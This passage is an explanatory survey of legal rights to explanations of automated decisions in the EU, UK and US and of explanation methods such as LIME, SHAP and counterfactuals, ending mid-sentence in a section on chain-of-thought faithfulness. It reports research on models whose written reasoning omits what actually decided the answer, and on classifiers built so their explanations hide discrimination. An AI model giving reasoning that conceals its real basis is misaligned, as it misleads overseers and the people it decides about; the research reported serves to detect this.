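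Article 86 of the AI Act contains a more general right. It covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as those used in recruitment and education, but excludes those for critical infrastructure. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant could ask even if a manager made the final choice. However, the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and Górski concludes that credit applicants will have to use the consumer credit directive instead.

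It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since its original date of 2 August 2026.

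An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The argument has some merit, and a court may have to settle the question. Until then, an organisation that uses a listed system would be safer preparing to answer requests.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate bill that would rewrite the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would make it much easier for a lender to automate refusals. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original article as the law.

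### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of Article 22, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The UK now generally allows fully automated decisions with serious effects as long as the organisation provides safeguards, whereas EU law forbids them unless an exception applies. The UK still applies the stricter approach to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

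A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The safeguards set no level of detail for this information. People in the UK also still have a right of access to information about the logic of automated decisions. British courts may well adopt the reasoning in CK's case, but they don't have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020.

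In practice, a British applicant whose file contains a wrong debt is probably about as well placed as a German one, since both can see their data and have a person review the decision. The German applicant is better placed if the lender had no legal basis for automating the decision, because the decision is then unlawful however well the lender explains it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

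In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants to a statement of specific reasons since 1977. Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, generally gives the lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. When the lender rejects an applicant, it must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. These requirements apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

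The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, but it has to name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with repayment is obscure.

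The commentary also suggests a way to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a points-based scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those averages were 28 points for payment record, 35 for income and 32 for time in the job, and the rejected applicant got 10, 20 and 30. The gaps are 18, 15 and 2 points, so the letter should give payment record and income as the reasons.

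A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so the lender would need another way to work out which ones mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. Like Rudin, the Bureau warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these explanations, which may be impossible with some black boxes.

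A circular only sets out how the bureau interprets the law. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on this one should first check that it is still in effect. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

The American rule is narrower than the European one but easier to enforce. An applicant gets a short list of factors with no explanation of how they combine, but doesn't have to prove that the decision was fully automated. The rule is also less useful to someone who wants to know what to change. "Income too low" is a specific reason, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much more they would need to earn.

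California will add a broader right on 1 January 2027. The state's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and Rijo reports that the Office of Administrative Law approved them that September. The rules apply when a business uses technology in place of a human to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. A decision with a human reviewer falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

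Under California's rules, people can ask a business what it used the system for, how the system processed their information and how the result affected the decision. The business can leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas in the EU it would have to show them to a regulator or court. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules will affect banks less than employers or landlords, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

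### Two American cases about secret scores

When the government makes the decision, Americans can also rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts have reached different conclusions about whether using a secret score violates this right.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument because he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court also held that a score may not determine a sentence, and that every report containing one must warn judges that the formula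 is secret and that some studies suggest the scores may treat minority offenders unfairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In the Houston case, a school district rated its teachers with software that estimated how much each one had improved pupils' test scores, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. The company that made the software kept its formulas secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also couldn't correct a mistake about one teacher without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's rating.

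In May 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. It accepted that the company was entitled to its secrets, but said that the remedy for an unfair policy based on a secret formula would be to overturn the policy. The case settled that October before reaching trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

The cases differ largely in how much weight the score carried. Górski says that American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS because the decision had a separate rationale. In Houston, a low rating alone could be the reason someone lost their job. This is similar to the test in the SCHUFA case, where the scoring counted as a decision because the bank nearly always followed the score.

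The distinction makes sense only if judges actually treat COMPAS as one consideration among many. A judge who is warned that the formula is secret knows to be careful, but not which way the score might be wrong. After seeing a high score, a judge can always find another reason for the sentence in the defendant's record, and may not know how much the score mattered. The Wisconsin court's rule is therefore hard to enforce. In Houston, by contrast, anyone could see how the district used the ratings.

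Neither case helps someone denied a loan by a private lender, because due process binds only the government. Neither court ordered anyone to publish a formula.

### Explanations or justifications

Critics of these laws say that an organisation can comply with them without helping people understand its decisions. Górski calls the technical explanations that companies provide a "regulatory fiction". Engineers developed most explanation methods to find faults in their own models. A consumer who learns that being 55 contributed 40% to a loan refusal still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to consider age, or what to do next. In studies that Górski cites, even lawyers found such output very different from the arguments and evidence they usually work with.

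Górski thinks the law should require a justification instead. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Górski points out that nobody asks for an account of how a judge's brain works. The parties receive the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, and they can challenge any of these on appeal. A Polish court that consults an expert can't just report that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks the same rule should apply to a bank that uses a credit score.

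This describes well what an applicant can use, and it fits the CJEU's view that a formula isn't an explanation. But separating the justification from the process that produced the decision creates a problem that Górski doesn't fully solve. Suppose the network marks down an applicant because of the format of their address, and the employee writing the letter notices that the applicant also has large debts. "Your debts are high for your income" would be a respectable justification, with facts and an argument, but it wouldn't be why the lender refused. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, guided by the output of explanation tools and a set of logical rules. Without a check on the result, that would make convincing but false letters much easier to produce.

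Some difference between a judge's motives and stated reasons is tolerable because an appeal court examines the reasons and can overturn the judgment if they don't support it. No one examines the lender's letter this way unless the applicant complains. The CJEU's requirement that the lender explain the principles "actually applied" is therefore worth keeping, whatever else the letter contains.

A lender can give one kind of truthful justification without understanding its network. It might write: "Of past borrowers with your score, 30% defaulted. We refuse applicants when that rate is above 20%, because our losses would exceed the interest we earn." The applicant can dispute the threshold and ask for the evidence behind the 30%, and a regulator can check both. But this letter alone probably wouldn't satisfy EU or American law, because the lender hasn't said which facts about the applicant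 mattered. The lender would have to add those facts, so it would need a reliable way to find them.

In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues compared several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and company directors' duty to check advice before acting on it. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet the requirements, mainly because it is hard to establish that an explanation is correct. A lender that sends the same tool's output to applicants, regulators and its own board may therefore fail to give any of them an adequate explanation, for a different reason in each case.

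## Producing an explanation and testing whether it is true and useful

Suppose the lender's network refuses an applicant and the lender has to say why. Staff can't work out the reason from the network's weights, so they run the network on altered versions of the application and see how the score changes. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals are common ways of summarising the results. Each summarises them differently, so an applicant can get three different explanations of the same refusal even when every method has been applied correctly.

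### One refused loan

The applicant has a low income and a past default but otherwise matches a reference applicant whom the lender would accept. Approval requires a score of at least 0.5.

| Income | Past default | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | No | 0.6 | Approve |
| Refused applicant's | No | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Reference applicant's | Yes | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Refused applicant's | Yes | 0.2 | Refuse |

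The table alone shows how correcting a fact would change the score. If the default turns out to be a clerical error, correcting it raises the score only to 0.4, and the applicant still doesn't get the loan. Correcting the income alone raises it to 0.3. But a real application might contain 30 facts. A table of every combination would have more than a billion rows, so the lender needs a summary.

### LIME

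LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many altered copies of a case, running the black box on each, and fitting a simple model to the results. The simple model is usually a weighted sum. In slightly simplified notation, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

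Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the original case and $z$ is an altered copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the simple model has to be most accurate for cases close to the applicant's. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many facts the explanation may include.

Suppose the lender halves a copy's weight for each fact changed in it. The best weighted sum for the refused loan then subtracts 0.13 for the income and 0.23 for the default. The applicant learns that both facts counted against them and that the default counted more, but not that correcting either one alone would leave them below 0.5. If the lender limits the explanation to one fact, the letter will mention only the default.

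The figures also depend on the lender's settings. If every copy counts equally, they become 0.15 and 0.25, although the network hasn't changed. With many facts, LIME draws its copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network's score bends sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The lender can at least measure how badly the sum fits.

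### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among its inputs, and called the method SHAP. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

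$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$. $f(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The bracket is the change in the score when input $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could join.

Two facts can be added in only two orders. Adding the income first lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4, and adding it second lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.2. Adding the default first lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3, and adding it second lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2.

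$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(-0.2-0.1)=-0.15 \qquad \phi_{\text{default}}=\tfrac12(-0.3-0.2)=-0.25$$

The shares add up to −0.40, exactly the gap between the two applicants. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division with three properties:

- The shares add up to the prediction.
- An input that is missing gets no share.
- An input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

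These properties make the division principled, but it can still mislead an applicant who treats it as advice. Removing the default would raise the applicant's score to 0.4, but the applicant could reasonably infer from the Shapley values that it would add 0.25 and bring the score to 0.45. If approval required 0.42, the applicant would expect a loan and still be refused.

The shares also depend on which applicant the lender uses for comparison. Suppose the lender picks a reference applicant who has the higher income but also a past default, and who scores 0.3. The refused applicant's default now gets a share of zero, because both people have one, and the income gets −0.1. These figures are correct, but they no longer show the main reason for the refusal.

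SHAP usually averages over a sample of past applicants. To save computation, it often treats the inputs as unrelated, so it may combine one person's income of $20,000 with another's mortgage of $900,000. The explanation then depends partly on the network's scores for implausible applicants.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by searching for the altered application $x'$ that solves

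$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

$y'$ is the score the applicant needs, and $d$ measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The search increases $\lambda$ until the altered application scores close enough to $y'$.

For the refused loan, the only row of the table that leads to approval changes both facts. The applicant learns that changing only one isn't enough, which neither LIME nor the Shapley values showed. But they don't learn which fact mattered more, and nobody can undo a default that really happened. The table also covers only two incomes, so an income above the reference applicant's might be enough on its own. The lender would have to test higher incomes to find out.

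The choice of distance measure $d$ affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With a plain measure of distance, the search tended to change earlier grades, because those vary over a short range, and for one student it returned a grade average of −1.6. The results became sensible once the researchers divided each change by how much that input typically varies.

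For the Black students, the smallest change included becoming white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But race may still have affected a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why the choice of counterfactual matters to someone who wants to object to a decision. If Kenji would have got a job with another year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white, an employer that mentions only the experience tells the truth but hides the discrimination. Advice has to concern things people can change, while objections often concern things they can't, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

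Checking for discrimination with counterfactuals is also laborious, because protected characteristics have to be tested in combination. Being white or being a man might not have helped a candidate on its own, but being a white man might have. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, so that the company doesn't choose which counterfactuals they see.

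### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for saliency maps, the kind of explanation DeGrave's team made from chest X-rays.

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that describes what the network learned should change completely. In the second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the real labels.

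Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network. People may accept such a map as an explanation because the outline of a bird fits what they expect an image classifier to use.

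*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, not that the map is faithful.

The lender can run the same test on its own explanations. It would shuffle the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels among its past loans, train a second network on the shuffled data, and explain the same refusals using each network. If the reasons are much the same, they don't describe what the real network learned about repayment.

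### When methods or models disagree

Many data scientists use several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who did this at American companies, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

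The researchers measured disagreement between explanations in several ways. The simplest is the share of the top few inputs that two explanations have in common. If one method lists default, income and age as the main reasons, and another lists default, debts and income, they agree on two out of three. Disagreement was common in tests of six methods on four datasets. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

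Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and the Shapley values gave different figures for the refused loan because they measure slightly different things. But a lender that can choose among methods can use the one that gives the most convenient reason, and the applicant won't know that there were others.

The same explanation method can rank a model's inputs differently after the model is retrained. Suppose two inputs carry similar information, such as income and the ratio of debts to income. One network may rely mostly on income, and an equally accurate retrained network mostly on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then change with retraining. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the networks or leave the two inputs tied. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, with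 a proof checked in Lean. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order of the inputs is uncertain. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It is less suitable for a letter to an applicant, because only one network refused them and the average may not describe any individual model.

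### What a list of contributions can't reveal

Suppose a network scores applicants using only income. The reference applicant earns $60,000 and scores 0.6, while the refused applicant earns $30,000 and scores 0.2. Any explanation method whose contributions must add up to the difference in scores will assign −0.4 to income, because income is the only input. But the score might rise steadily between the two incomes in one network, and fall to 0.1 at $35,000 before rising in another. The explanation would be −0.4 for both networks, even though a $5,000 raise would help the refused applicant under the first and hurt them under the second.

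*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The proof covers methods, such as SHAP, that are both *complete* (the contributions add up as above) and *linear* (inputs that act separately in the model get separate explanations). If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as with most neural networks, such a method is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether raising an input will raise the score, or whether the model responds to that input at all near the case in question.

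The theorem concerns the worst case, and someone who knows more about the model can do better. For example, the explanations are reliable if the model is a weighted sum. Selbæk and Hammer also learned a lot about their black boxes from SHAP values, but they combined values from many people, while an applicant gets only their own.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a specific question and running the model to answer it, which works with any black box. For example, a lender can find out whether a $5,000 raise would help an applicant by entering the higher income and looking at the score.

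Developers can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can discriminate by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a lender's explanations as evidence that its model is fair. Wachter and colleagues, like Kroll, would instead use statistics on many decisions to look for systematic bias.

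These findings make some recent advice look too confident. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rank ten explanation methods by how well they suit the Act. They score each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weight the scores by what each article seems to require. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee a decision, came second with 0.68. LIME scored no higher than 3 out of 5 on any property.

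The scores are judgments based on published research. ChatGPT drafted them, and the authors then changed every one. SHAP got 5 out of 5 for naming all the inputs that matter and no others, and 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation. These high scores are hard to reconcile with the findings of Bilodeau's and Slack's teams. When SHAP uses no shortcuts, it computes its own quantity exactly, but an applicant may need a different quantity. The authors warn that their scores don't prove legal compliance, and a lender shouldn't use them in place of tests on its own network.

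### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Common explanation methods offer weak grounds for overturning a decision, according to a mathematical analysis in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026). The analysis tested a frequent defense of explanations, that they help people catch bad decisions.

Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns $40,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have accepted them with $40,100. The applicant objects that two people so alike should get the same answer. Even if that is right, the mistake might be the approval at $40,100 rather than the refusal. Often the objection doesn't show that there was a mistake at all, because any cut-off will separate some people who are nearly identical. LIME might also show that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's score. That suggests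 the network is inaccurate somewhere near this applicant, but most models make mistakes somewhere near any given case, and the refusal could still be correct. The researchers prove similar results for LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, on the generous assumption that people's intuitions about the decision are right.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence. One is an error in the file whose correction would reverse the decision. By this standard, the refused applicant couldn't overturn the decision by disproving the default alone, because the corrected score is still only 0.4. A second kind is an important fact that the model didn't use, such as the dated drafts of a student whom software has flagged for cheating.

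The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks in the same way, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Either 30 or 70 of the networks are wrong, depending on which decision is right given the facts on file, so a network chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

The researchers want lenders to tell applicants about such splits. That would be useful, but the 30% isn't the probability that this refusal was wrong. The bound would be the same if 70 networks approved and 30 refused, although the applicant would then have a much stronger complaint. Even if all 100 networks agreed to refuse, the refusal could still be wrong, because they all learned from the same records.

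### Do explanations help people make decisions?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Framework Helps Consumers Understand Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes an experiment in which 1,205 American adults imagined applying for a car loan. The researchers randomly approved or rejected each person and gave them one of several explanations or none. Approved people rated the explanations more highly, whichever one they received. Among those rejected, only people given both a general account of the system and one about their own case found a neural network's decision fairer and more intuitive than people given no explanation did. The study measured people's opinions, so it can't show whether they understood the decision or could have spotted a mistake.

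Other experiments have tested how people use explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but the model used either two facts or eight, and only some people could see its formula. People who saw a formula with two facts were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. The formula was the model itself, so these results can't be blamed on an inaccurate explanation of the model.

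In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

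Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They randomly assigned 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without heat maps of the chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that treated being 80 or older as a sign of pneumonia.

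| Help the clinicians received | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with heat maps | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heat maps | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by about two percentage points, but this could easily have been chance, since the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A hospital could not have relied on them to protect its patients from a biased model.

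The best evidence that explanations help comes from people who were looking for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this because the test posts contained the same words.

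In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which wolves stood in snow and huskies didn't. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After LIME highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The experiment was small, but it shows that an explanation can reduce misplaced trust in a model. The fault was obvious once the snow was highlighted, because anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf. It is harder for a clinician with one patient and a coloured patch on an X-ray to tell whether the model has relied on something irrelevant.

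Overall accuracy can make an explanation look more useful to reviewers than it is. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 loans. Without explanations, reviewers accept 70 of its 80 correct decisions and overrule 8 of its 20 mistakes, so 78 final decisions are right. With explanations, they accept 76 and overrule 5, so 81 are right. Explanations seem to have helped, but only because reviewers now agree with the network more often. If they behave the same way with a group for whom the network is right only half the time, about 64 decisions in 100 will be right without explanations and 60 with them. (These numbers are invented.)

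### Checks to make before showing an explanation

The lender should make these checks in order and repeat them whenever it retrains the network. If it can use a readable model instead, it can skip most of them.

1. Write down who the explanation is for and what they need to know. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual about things they can change. One who suspects a mistake needs to see the facts on file.
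2. Record the settings, including the reference applicant, the measure of distance and the number of facts shown. Change each one within reason. If the main reasons change too, either explain the comparison in the letter ("compared with applicants who had no past default") or use another method.
3. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, then separately retrain it on shuffled labels. Reject any method whose explanations stay the same.
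4. Check the claims by running the network. Take a large sample of past refusals, change the facts that each explanation names, alone and together, and see whether the scores move as the explanation implies. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, set a stricter standard for simple models that imitate a black box. The imitation has to agree with the original on every case observed so far, and its makers have to correct it whenever a new case contradicts it.
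5. Run the method again with a different random seed, and compare it with a second method. If they disagree about whether a fact helped or hurt, run the network with that fact changed. Don't choose the more convenient answer.
6. Test for discrimination separately, using the network's decisions about many people. Let somebody outside the lender choose the cases and the questions.
7. Try the explanation on the people who will use it. Ask applicants what they would do next, and check whether it would work. If staff review the decisions, repeat the test on old cases from the model comparison, with and without the explanation.
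8. Keep a record of the network's version, the settings and the results of these checks, so that an auditor can repeat them. Send the explanation together with the facts on file, and let the applicant ask what the score would be if some of them were different. The refused applicant could then find out that removing the default would raise their score only to 0.4, before spending months trying to get it removed.

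## Language models trained on outcomes and the reasons they give

The lender's network produces only a number, so the lender needs a separate method to explain it. A language model can give reasons of its own. Suppose an insurer uses one to handle home insurance claims, and a customer claims for a ceiling ruined by a leak. The model writes several paragraphs about the photographs, the plumber's report and the policy, then refuses the claim on the grounds that the leak was gradual and the policy covers only sudden ones. Researchers call the text that a model writes on the way to an answer its *chain of thought*. The model may still be a black box, because this text can leave out whatever decided the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model got there.

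The usual training method does little to prevent this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and software checks only the final answers. Training then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including steps that were wrong or contributed nothing. Suppose the insurer trains its model on past claims and rewards it for matching the staff's decisions. An attempt in which the model relied on the customer's postcode but wrote about gradual leaks would earn the same reward as one in which it relied on the plumber's report.

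### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers can instead reward the steps, which moves training towards the process end of the spectrum that Stuhlmüller and Byun described. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade school mathematics. One version of the model learned from its own attempts that had reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers counted wrong final answers and had people look for wrong steps in solutions with right final answers. In some tests they added a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, to help pick the best of 96 attempts.

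| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only, plus a reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps, plus a reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewards for each step, plus a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Checking only the answers would have shown little difference between the first two versions, even though far more of the first version's correct answers rested on faulty working. The step figures are rough because they come from only 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if only one did.

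Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder problems and models based on GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or unclear. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were right, then had each choose among many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model chose a right solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

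Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions. Training on steps still worked better. But they tested only how well the models graded solutions, and did not use the rewards to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI said at the time that nobody knew whether the result would extend beyond mathematics. It might not extend easily to insurance, where two experienced claims handlers could disagree about a step such as "the staining suggests a slow leak".

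Both experiments measured whether the steps were correct. A model could write faultless steps and still get its answer in some other way.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this directly with two measures. For *causal importance*, they cut off a chain of thought after its first $k$ tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it gives its original answer at that point, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is

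$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it ranges from 0 when they are equal to 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the claims model is already 95% likely to refuse when it starts writing, and that probability gradually rises to 97%, no term in the sum exceeds about 0.002. The score is then almost zero, meaning the text made almost no difference. If the probability of refusal instead stays at 20% for the first half of the text and then jumps to 97%, each term in the first half is about 0.52 and the score is about 0.26.

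*Sufficiency* measures whether the text contains enough information to work out the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and have another model infer it from the remaining text twice, once with the original question and once without. The text scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. "The leak lasted three months, and the policy excludes leaks of more than two weeks" would probably score 1, while "I have weighed the evidence against the policy" would probably score 0. The measure is lenient, since text can score 1 with some of its steps missing. The reasoning given for a refusal can also be sufficient but have no causal importance, if the refusal was already determined before the model generated any text.

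Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of task, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus, and rewarded only the final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but had no clear relationship with causal importance (0.17). So as a model's answers improve, its text can become more convincing even if the answers don't depend on it more.

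The researchers suspected that the model could do many of the tasks without reasoning in writing, so they trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did about as well, and slightly better on average. On tasks where at least one score had ended high, the version that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

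They found two remedies. One is to have the model imitate a few good explanations before reinforcement learning starts. They tested this on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, using explanations written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved when there were enough examples.

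The other remedy is to add either score to the reward:

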